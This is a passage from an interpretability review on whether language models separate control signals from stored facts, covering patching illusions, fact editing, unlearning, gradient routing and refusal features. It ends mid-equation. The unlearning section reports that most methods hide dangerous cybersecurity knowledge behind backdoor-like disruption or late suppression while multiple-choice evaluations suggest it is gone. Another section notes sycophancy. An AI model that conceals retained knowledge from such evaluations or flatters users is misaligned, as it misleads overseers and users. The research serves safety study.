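The same signal must also lead to different answers on different questions. The small model that answered YES to every logic problem had the same constant for every conclusion, but that constant favored one response, so it was a response bias. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) shows how easily a bias could pass for control. It counts a direction as shared if, for moral, normative and descriptive statements, adding and subtracting it move the model's judgment in opposite directions by at least a set amount, with the same sign for all three types. A direction for the model's stance met this standard in all 14 models.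 This is good evidence that the direction works across subjects, but it pushes the judgment one way, so it specifies the response.

GPT-2's method in the task with Mary and John comes closer to separating control from content. According to earlier work summarized in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), four attention heads write a signal whose main part means "don't attend to the first name" or "don't attend to the second name". The heads that copy the name use this signal to choose which position to copy from. The position signal has two values however many names exist, and the same value would select Mary in one sentence and Anna in another.

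### Double dissociation

The two-way test resembles double dissociation, an argument neuropsychologists use. One patient fails at one task and succeeds at another, while a second patient, with damage elsewhere, shows the reverse pattern. One patient alone is weaker evidence because the failed task may be more vulnerable to damage of any kind. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who defined the term in 1955, thought conclusive proof of separate functions required the double pattern.

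*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) describes a double dissociation in a neural network that had no separable components. The network learned to pronounce 40 words through their meanings. Removing connections from the letters to the first hidden layer mainly impaired its reading of abstract words. Removing connections to a group of "clean-up" units, which helped the network settle on an exact meaning, mainly impaired its reading of concrete words. Yet the network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so the clean-up units helped more with reading them, and the network depended less on the direct route from letters to meaning.

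In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan got a similar pattern by disrupting how a network learned. They trained a single network to form English past tenses, and it learned all of them. A version with 80% of its connections missing from the start got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions right. Another version, whose training examples often lacked the regular ending, got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions right.

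Not everyone accepts that such results undermine the inference to modules. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, argues that Plaut's two sites do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and that the disagreement is mostly about whether to call them modules. Bullinaria warns that in very small networks single units act as modules, and that the double dissociations this produces disappear as the network grows. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, attribute the apparent double dissociations in their own single-mechanism network to the tails of a bell curve. If a researcher damages a network often enough, a few cases will look selective by chance.

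Davies points out in *Double Dissociation* that a double dissociation supports separate modules only to the extent that they explain the evidence better than the alternatives do, so it is not proof. By the same reasoning, a clean two-way table is good evidence of causal separation but leaves open whether there is structural separation. Language model researchers have a great advantage over neuropsychologists because they can damage the same network thousands of times and report the whole distribution of results instead of the most striking case.

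### Misleading directions, edits and patches

Perpendicular directions are weak evidence that control is separate from content. The cosine between two random vectors in *d* dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For *d* = 4,096 that is 0.016, so a cosine of 0.03 between a control direction and a content direction is no evidence that training separated them. Perpendicular directions also don't guarantee independent readings. If all activations lie on a sphere of radius 1, a reading of 0.9 along one direction limits the reading along any perpendicular direction to 0.44. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) uses such a sphere to prove the general point. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) showed that perpendicular directions need not be independent under intervention either.

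A direction may also carry information that the model doesn't rely on. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets. A probe could read the nesting depth from the activations, but removing the directions it used did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Masking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967. Further interventions showed that the depth directions still help determine where the attention head attends. Information can also affect a model's output where probes find little of it. In the image models of *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), patching some tokens in the middle layers flipped the model's count of objects, even though probes recovered little about the count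 from those tokens.

A successful edit to a fact is poor evidence that the edited weights stored it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) located 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by patching clean activations into a run with a scrambled subject, a few layers at a time. They then edited the weights at various layers to replace each fact with a false one. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edit worked, and adding the location results raised this to only 94.8%. Presumably, changing a behavior by editing a component is also poor evidence that the component selects that behavior.

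Makelov and colleagues suggest that such an edit can work by activating a normally inactive pathway, the problem that Grant and colleagues also describe. Their example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

Only the third unit passes *x* to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect but is always zero. If we patch the activation from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 3, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), the hidden state becomes (4, 1, 3) and the output is 2 + 3 = 5, the same as in the *x* = 5 run. The network therefore seems to store *x* along this direction, although the patch did not change the third unit.

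Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. Patching a whole MLP layer strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8%, but patching a single trained direction within that layer reduced the preference by 46.7%. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden axes in the toy network swaps the roles of the real and illusory directions.

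A useful check is to patch the whole activation as well and compare the effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction, and training a direction to have a large effect tends to find such parts. The check would flag the GPT-2 direction, whose effect of 46.7% far exceeds the whole activation's −8%. It would miss the toy case, where the misleading patch moves the output exactly as far as patching the whole state does.

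Researchers can also fool themselves by allowing too much freedom in how they map a network onto a theory. To show that a network implements an algorithm, they choose an alignment map from its activations to the algorithm's variables, swap the value of a variable, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. Their maps reached 100% accuracy on the task with the two names even in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With an unrestricted map, researchers could therefore find separate "control" and "content" variables in any model. They can guard against this by restricting the map in advance, for example to linear functions, and by running the same analysis on an untrained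 network.

### Hard cases

A model in a state that makes it answer in French gives "Londres" as the capital of the United Kingdom and "Varsovie" as the capital of Poland. The state doesn't determine which city the model names, so it is a control signal for questions about capitals. But if someone asks the model which language it is using, the same state supplies the content of the answer. Whether a state counts as control or content depends on the set of responses under study, so a researcher has to specify that set before running the test.

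A stored rule such as "do not discuss X" is harder to classify because it links content to a policy. The link is an association in the weights, so it belongs to the content store, like the rules that Miller and Cohen place in the connections of the prefrontal cortex. The state the rule produces when X comes up may still be a control signal. If the model enters the same avoiding state for X, Y and Z, that state carries no information about what the model would otherwise have answered, and an editor could cut the link from X while keeping everything the model knows about X. Deleting the model's knowledge of X might also stop the rule from applying, in which case the separation would be one-way. If the model instead has a different stock reply for each forbidden topic, there is no common signal.

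The last case is a neuron that detects a context and writes a fact. Its key matches texts about the location of Rome, and its value pushes the output toward "Italy". The key and the value are different weights, but this structural separation is trivial because every MLP neuron has it. The neuron's activation is high only when the answer is Italy, so a high activation is enough to identify the answer. The whole neuron is therefore content, because a control signal must be the same for every answer. A neuron that responded to any question about location, and strengthened whichever country other components had retrieved, would be a control component.

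## How a transformer stores facts, and whether they can be changed alone

In the usual account of how transformers store knowledge, the basic unit is a neuron that detects a context and writes a fact. Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed this account in 2021, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, and collected the passages that activated each neuron most. Human annotators found at least one recognizable pattern for every neuron. The patterns were mostly superficial in the lower layers, such as passages ending in the same word, and were more often topics in the upper layers, such as television shows.

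Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's value vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promoted. In the upper layers, the highest-scoring token matched the actual next token in the passage that most activated the neuron only about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the lowest ten layers, the rate was close to zero. A single neuron also usually didn't determine a layer's prediction. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's highest-scoring token was not the highest-scoring token of any of its neurons.

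### One fact through the layers

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains factual recall with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a model should continue with "basketball". His example appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of expert responses to an Anthropic paper.

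At the token "Jordan", the residual stream at first represents little besides that token. Attention then adds the information that the previous token was "Michael". Together, the two names match the keys of neurons in the MLP layers, whose values add what the model has stored about the player, including basketball but also Chicago. At the later token "of", the stream comes to represent a request for a sport, and attention copies basketball from the position of "Jordan".

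Because attention only looks backward, the lookup at "Jordan" can't depend on the words after it. If the text had asked for a city instead, the activations at "Jordan" would have been identical and only the later retrieval would have differed. The request for a sport therefore has much in common with the color-naming signal in the Stroop model, since the same request after "Serena Williams" should yield "tennis". (If the question comes before the name, nothing in the architecture guarantees this order.)

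However, the later step stores some of the content as well as selecting from it. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva and other colleagues found that the attention heads that extract the attribute often hold mappings from subjects to attributes in their own weights.

### The neuron as gate and store

The MLP layers have the same problem at a smaller scale. In many current models, a neuron has two keys instead of one. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe its activation as the product of a gate and a second reading of the stream:

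$$a_u = \mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot g_u)\,(x \cdot p_u), \qquad \mathrm{output}_u = a_u v_u$$

The function SiLU(*z*) is close to zero when *z* is strongly negative and close to *z* when *z* is large and positive. The first factor therefore turns the neuron on or off, and the second sets the size and sign of what it adds, while the vector $v_u$ stays the same. An MLP neuron gates a vector that it stores itself, whereas the gates in O'Reilly and Frank's model act on information from elsewhere.

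Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working at Anthropic, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). The network adds a fixed push toward some output, but only in certain contexts. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), has a good example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron in layer 28 activates for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is a mess. Judged by its output, it does one thing, which is to push the model toward "John". (Its activation is negative in both cases, so what it adds is the reverse of its value vector.)

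Suppose someone wants this neuron to stop supplying the name of the hacking tool. The following is a toy version with a single key *k*, in which unit vectors $c_1$ and $c_2$ represent the password context and the Gospel context. The editor can remove the part of the key that matches the password context:

$$k' = k - (k \cdot c_1)\,c_1, \qquad k' \cdot c_2 = k \cdot c_2 - (k \cdot c_1)(c_1 \cdot c_2)$$

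If the key originally matched each context with a strength of 4 and the contexts overlap by 0.1, editing the key reduces its match to the password context to 0 but its match to the Gospel context only to 3.6. Editing the value instead would damage both facts equally. Editing the key, which acts as the gate, is therefore the cleaner way to delete the fact, but it still removes content, because the association between the tool and "John" is part of what the model stores. That association is the pairing of a key with a value, so neither vector holds it alone.

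According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the two studies, removing a fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts that Shone and Dunlap tested. When they intervened on the neurons that help recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model still answered, but it named Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez. In terms of the two-way test, the intervention changed the content without changing the readiness to answer. A separable system should show this pattern, though a single example can't establish it.

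Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire traced which components drive each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and which use its output. They also found that most neurons had one function, or one that far outweighed the others. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

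That sparsity figure comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. If facts follow the same trend, changing one fact in a larger model will require changing more neurons.

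### Stored content and active content

A fact stored in the weights is there no matter what the model is reading. Active content is what the activations represent while the model reads a particular text. For example, "basketball" becomes active once the model has read "Michael Jordan", though it was already stored in the weights. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a way to read some of a model's active content as a list of words.

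Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the stream at one layer would affect the stream at the end of the network, at the same position and all later ones. They average this effect over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position *t*. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding gives one vector for every token in the vocabulary. An activation along the "soccer" vector makes the model more likely to output "soccer" at some point, though not necessarily next. The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to how a particular text uses the concept. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by combining a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10%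 of the variance in the model's activations.

The researchers tested the J-space's role by swapping concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. The model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. For each concept, the researchers took the activations just before the model's answer to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into its J-space part, which held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. A swap counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs.

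| What they swapped, at equal strength | Success |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

Also holding the relevant J-space readings at their original values reduced the 5% to zero. The remainder seems to have affected the answer only by re-creating the concept in the J-space later.

Some of this advantage is built in, because the lens selects vectors for their effect on output words. A test with unstated intermediate steps is more convincing. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider without outputting that word. Swapping the model's internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 90 prompts of this type, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept's representation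 changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the rest of the representation did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the J-space was held fixed.

Other swaps changed the active content without changing the stored content. When the researchers swapped in "China" for "France", the model answered questions about the capital, language and continent with Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The facts about China came from the weights, which the researchers had not changed. Across all the categories they tried, the swaps put the right answer first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

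The J-space experiments distinguish representations that many processes can use from those that serve automatic processes, which is different from separating control from stored content. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it read the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both cases, but only the answer about the author depended on it. Whatever keeps the text in Spanish is also active, but outside the J-space, and it looks more like a control signal than the label does because it affects every word without being any of them.

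Line lengths show a similar division. A model that continues text with fixed-width lines has to track the number of characters, yet no count appeared in the J-space while it did so. When the model was asked for the count, numbers appeared there, and swapping them changed the length it reported from 46 to 65. The model can thus use the same information automatically or flexibly, depending on the task. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, attributes the flexible use to how the network is connected. It reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from and write to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones.

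Some J-space contents resemble control signals. In one experiment, the model saw a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and was told that the last outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the J-space, and swapping them reversed the model's choice. But because the series always ended in A, "repeat" always meant A, so we can't tell from this result whether the J-space held a rule for choosing or just the answer.

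Removing the J-space's strongest contents, which leaves the weights unchanged, barely affected multiple-choice scores on the general knowledge test MMLU. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, Sonnet 4.5 scored well below a smaller, intact model after the heaviest version of the removal. A researcher who measured knowledge only by multiple choice would therefore conclude that the facts were untouched, even though the TriviaQA results alone might suggest that many of them were gone.

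Nanda replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, though he regards the lens as a rough approximation that misses concepts without a token of their own. In the same collection, Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the work, point out that the J-space's directions run entirely through units that also carry the automatic content, so even this division is not structural.

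### Editing one fact

Researchers have tried to change stored content directly since at least 2022, when Meng, Bau and colleagues published *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used the kind of patching that Hase and colleagues later used on GPT-J, and traced facts mainly to the MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject. They then changed the weights in one of these layers so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These edits often worked, but the tracing turned out to be little help in choosing which layer to edit.

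The arithmetic of the edit shows why it is hard to change one fact alone. Let *a* be the list of neuron activations in a layer and *W* the matrix whose columns are their value vectors, so that the layer outputs *Wa*. For the Eiffel Tower the activations are $a_*$, and the editor wants the output $o_*$. Meng and colleagues used

$$W' = W + \frac{(o_* - W a_*)\,(C^{-1}a_*)^{\top}}{a_*^{\top} C^{-1} a_*}$$

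where *C* records how neurons tend to activate together in ordinary text. For any other subject with activations *a*, the output moves along the same vector, $o_* - Wa_*$, multiplied by

$$r(a) = \frac{a_*^{\top} C^{-1} a}{a_*^{\top} C^{-1} a_*}$$

For the Eiffel Tower, *r* is 1. If *r* is 0.2 for the Louvre, the edit also pushes the Louvre toward Rome, but a fifth as strongly. *AlphaEdit* (Fang et al., 2025) restricts the edit so that this spillover is close to zero on a large sample of facts to be preserved, which helps protect them and similar facts.

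An edit can also change too little, since one change to the world usually implies others. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen, Geva and colleagues tested whether models given 5,000 edits also updated the facts that follow from them. If someone has a new son, for example, that person's other children gain a brother. Edited models often failed to draw such conclusions. Stating the new fact in the prompt, instead of editing the model's stored facts, gave the best results on the benchmark.

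In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang and colleagues found that editing methods corrected real errors in question answering only 38.5% of the time, compared with the roughly 96% success rate reported in previous work. Earlier tests had fed the model the correct tokens of the answer as it went along, so one mistake could not lead to the next. Yang and colleagues removed this help. They also found that the methods failed drastically after 1,000 edits in a row.

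### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning is more ambitious than editing. It aims to remove a whole body of knowledge from a trained model, usually because that knowledge is dangerous, while keeping the rest. Developers commonly test the model with questions on that subject and take a low score to mean it has forgotten.

Shone and Dunlap tested public models that had undergone unlearning of cybersecurity material, using the 1,987 multiple-choice questions in WMDP-cyber. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers also left out the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, 新智元 reports. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most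 of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge without removing it.

The hiding took two main forms. In some models, text about cybersecurity acted like a backdoor trigger and disrupted the internal computation. In others, the answer seemed to form partway through the network, and the last layers then suppressed it. This late suppression resembles a closed output gate in O'Reilly and Frank's model of working memory.

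The developers meant to change stored content, but their interventions changed behavior a lot and knowledge only a little. In the two-way test, that is the pattern expected from an intervention on control. These results are decent evidence that training can alter what a model says about a subject without erasing what it has stored. They are weaker evidence for a common control signal, because an intervention can also change behavior by disrupting the computation, without acting on anything that selects behavior.

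The ranking measure also has limits. A model can sometimes pick the right answer from its wording, without the relevant knowledge, so some correct rankings may not reflect hidden facts. The nine models that did not meet the standard may have lost the knowledge, or they may still store it in a form that the measure does not detect. A useful comparison would be a model that never learned the material.

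### Keeping facts out, or in one place

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. To test whether the knowledge was absent or only hidden, they trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this further training more than ten times as well as models given existing safeguards after pretraining.

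The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so removing the stored facts had not removed the ability to reason with them. General benchmarks, however, are poor evidence about selection. For the two-way test, one would also want to know whether filtered and unfiltered models decline, hedge or attempt an answer equally often.

Filtering depends on good labels, and a large collection of text will always contain some passages that the filter misses. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024, deals with this by letting the model learn the material in a place chosen beforehand. Ordinary training changes every weight a little in response to each text. Gradient routing multiplies the change by a mask *m* that depends on the text *x*:

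$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size and *L* for the prediction loss, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For a text labeled "virology", for example, the mask is 1 on a reserved group of weights and 0 elsewhere. After training, the developer deletes the reserved group. Unlabeled texts on the subject tend to do less harm than expected, because the reserved weights already predict them well and so take up much of what the model learns from them, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

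Shilov, Cloud and colleagues improved gradient routing in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They removed one language from a small bilingual model and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, their version lost less general ability for a given amount of forgetting than either data filtering or the earlier version. Retraining the model to recover the biology took seven times as many steps as after a standard unlearning method.

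Here, one body of content is structurally separate from the rest because the developers imposed that separation during training. They had to choose the subject before training began, and the experiments used models far smaller than leading ones. Anything the model learns from biology texts can end up in the reserved weights, including habits of answering questions about biology, so deleting those weights would remove the habits along with the facts.

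## Components that choose between competing answers

Developers can design parts of a transformer to select behavior and reserve other weights for content. Gates, which regulate the flow of information from other components, can be part of the architecture or emerge unplanned during training.

### Routers in mixture-of-experts models

Gated MLP neurons are one example of a built-in gate. A mixture-of-experts model also has a gate that acts on other components. Instead of one large MLP block, a layer has many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the standard formulas:

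$$g_i(x) = \mathrm{softmax}_i(W_r x), \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert *i*, $W_r$ contains the router's weights, which produce a score for every expert, and *T* is the set of the few highest-scoring experts. For each token, such a model runs only the experts in *T*, so it may use just 2 to 15% of its parameters at a time.

Routers seem to sort tokens by content rather than behavior, which makes it harder to edit behavior alone than if, say, one expert handled flattery and another candor. But they don't seem to sort by broad subjects such as medicine or law. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 sparse features that best predicted whether a token would go there, and compared them with about 50 clusters of features with similar meanings. An expert devoted to one subject would draw all 20 from one cluster. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model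 from OpenAI, the 20 features came from an average of 11.3 clusters, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment. One likely cause of this spread is that training rewards distributing tokens evenly over experts, so when a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router has to split each subject among many experts.

Routing also depends on fine details of the text. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found late-layer experts in OLMoE, a small open model, with functions as narrow as closing brackets in LaTeX code. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), the word "bank" went to mostly different experts in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", with a 14% overlap in the first two routing steps.

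Routing seems to depend less on behavior than on topic. *THESIS-MoE* (Hassani, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites Zhang and colleagues for this finding, and it fits the paper's own results on sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to match the user's stated opinion. Shifting the router away from the experts associated with that opinion removed only part of the sycophancy and damaged the model's general knowledge. Editing what selected heads and experts computed, in proportion to how strongly the opinion registered there, removed up to 90% of the sycophancy, though it also damaged general knowledge somewhat.

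A component that controls how a model handles harmful requests should be the same in Hindi and in English. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied a model built for English and several Indian languages, looking for experts whose use tracked whether a request was harmful. Midway through the network, the top ten experts for English and for the Indian languages had an average overlap of 0.43, where 1 would mean identical lists. At the last layer, the overlap was 0.03, no higher than chance.

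A router is therefore a poor source of control signals as defined here, although it only selects experts. Its state changes with the content of the text even when the instructions stay the same, and choosing an expert also means choosing which stored content to use.

### A gate that emerged in training

Transformers have no built-in working memory, but a small transformer can learn to gate information much as O'Reilly and Frank's model does. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer with two layers, two attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks, trained on a text version of the task that Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank gave to people. At each step, the model receives a symbol, one of two registers (slots in memory) and an instruction to "store" or "ignore" the symbol. It compares the symbol with the register's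 contents.

In the first layer, the model gathers each step's instruction, register and symbol into a single position. In the second, it attends to the step that last stored something in the relevant register. Steps marked "store" received 86.8% of the second layer's attention and steps marked "ignore" only 0.4%. Traylor and colleagues then patched only the key of a stored step, using the key from a text that said "ignore" at that point, and attention always moved away from the step. When they patched only the query, using one that referred to the other register, attention always moved to the symbol stored there.

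The keys thus act as the input gate and the queries as the output gate. In a toy version, a step scores 4 if its key contains "store" and another 4 if its register matches the query. In a text with one step for each combination of these conditions, softmax gives 96% of the attention to the step that meets both and about 2% to each step that meets only one. The real model must also prefer the most recent of several stored symbols. An ignored symbol remains in the earlier text, where the transformer can still attend to it, but the closed gate gives it very little attention.

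The query is a good example of a control signal. It depends on the register in the current step and not on the symbol, so the same query can retrieve different symbols in different sequences. The keys separate control from content less cleanly, because each holds the instruction, the register and the symbol together. Both gates operate inside the same heads, so removing a head could not disable one gate without affecting the other.

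Attention does not guarantee that a model will learn these gates. Of 20 further models with different random starting weights, all got at least 94% of the answers right, but only five were perfect, and some of the others failed the patching tests, with scores as low as 49%. Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) expanded the study under the same title and varied the task. When each register had its own symbols, and ignored steps had theirs, neither gate emerged, because the model could solve the task by memorizing which symbols went where. When the registers had separate symbols but "ignore" could apply to any of them, the model learned an input gate but no output gate. Models trained on the full task were right 99.7% of the time on pairings of symbol and register that never occurred in training, compared with 89% and 77% for models trained on the two easier versions.

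If larger models learn in the same way, whether control separates from content will depend on the training data. Training favors representing "which register" separately from "which symbol" only if the two vary independently. If post-training always paired one subject with one response, such as questions about Xinjiang with denials, it would not favor separating them, and the tendency to deny could end up tied to the subject.

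### Answering from the prompt or from memory

A language model often has two answers available, one in its weights and one in its prompt. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement such as "The capital of France is London", a question about the capital of France, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely on it alone. A model passed an item only if it answered "Paris" when told to ignore the context and "London" when told to rely on it. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct most closely, after fine-tuning it on this task.

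Patching the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last token, from a run with one instruction into a run with the other, was enough to flip the answer in either direction. These layers more likely write which source to use than supply the answer itself, because the prompt's answer remained improbable in the residual stream until after layer 24. Later layers would then fetch the answer from that source.

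Minder and colleagues then trained a single direction *u* at layer 16, of length 1, so that swapping the part of the activation along *u* would flip the answer. To steer the model, they replaced that part with a constant:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u + c\,u$$

They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set *c* to 6 to get the prompt's answer or −6 to get the remembered one. The model got both answers right on 83% of items, compared with 95% when it had the instruction and no steering.

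Because *c* is a constant, the same −6 has to produce "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy. It therefore cannot contain either answer. This constant is about the closest match found in a language model to the color-naming signal in the Stroop model.

The direction also worked in models without the fine-tuning. In the ordinary instruct model, steering reached 73% with no examples in the prompt, far better than the instruction did. In the base model, steering scored 0% with no examples, which Minder and colleagues attribute to the model's lack of training in following instructions. With ten examples, however, steering the base model worked better than giving it the instruction, and better than steering the fine-tuned model. Pretraining had probably produced something like this direction. The same method found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

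Because training selected the direction for its effect, it might work through a normally inactive pathway, like the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues describe. However, models did better on the task the more the two instructions themselves shifted their activations along *u* (correlation 0.908), which counts against this possibility. A full two-way test would also require replacing a stored fact, such as the capital of France, and checking that the reading along *u* stays the same.

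The signal is a single direction, but several attention layers write it and later layers respond to it. An earlier paper, *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), instead proposed that some attention heads promote the remembered answer and others promote the prompt's answer, with no head doing both. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that influential heads can favor either answer, depending on the prompt. Removing one head from Gemma-2b raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 when a single sentence contradicted the model's memory, but lowered it by 0.17 when a coherent paragraph did. Two of the four heads with the largest effects in the single-sentence case showed this reversal in the paragraph case.

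Interventions on several components also interfered with one another. With a coherent paragraph in the prompt, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. This rose to 0.24 when Li and colleagues intervened on the best three components, but only to 0.14 when they intervened on the best ten. The results are compatible with those of Minder and colleagues if an earlier signal determines what the heads retrieve. Someone editing the model would then do better to change the signal than to remove heads.

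Two remembered answers can also conflict. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), interventions on about 30 attention heads resolved such conflicts as intended in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, when the facts came from synthetic biographies. It is less clear that one signal could resolve every such conflict. A signal to "use the prompt" means the same thing whether the question is about France or Italy, but two answers that both come from memory may have no comparable label for a signal to refer to.

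### A refusal feature that blocks the right answer

A user's apparent intentions, like instructions, can change which answer a model selects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary results on how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when the user seems to have harmful intentions. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. Guessing would score 50%, so the model was not reliably choosing the wrong option and behaved more as if it had lost access to the right one.

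With the harmful statement present, a sparse feature that marks correct answers was weaker overall but still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so most of the information was still present. However, the attention heads that normally carry the right option forward no longer attended to it reliably. The failure therefore began before the last layers and was not a late reversal of a correct choice.

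In these heads, the query normally contains a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer, which raises the attention score wherever a key contains the correct-answer feature. Under harm pressure, the query also contains a feature that Anthropic's researchers call "refuse and redirect", which is active in ordinary text when the model turns down a harmful request and offers an alternative. This feature reduces attention to keys that mark harmful phrases by 3.4 standard deviations relative to random pairs of features, but it barely interacts with the correct-answer feature.

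A toy calculation illustrates how such a feature can hide the right answer without referring to it. Let the attention score for option *j* be

$$s_j = 4c_j - 4r h_j$$

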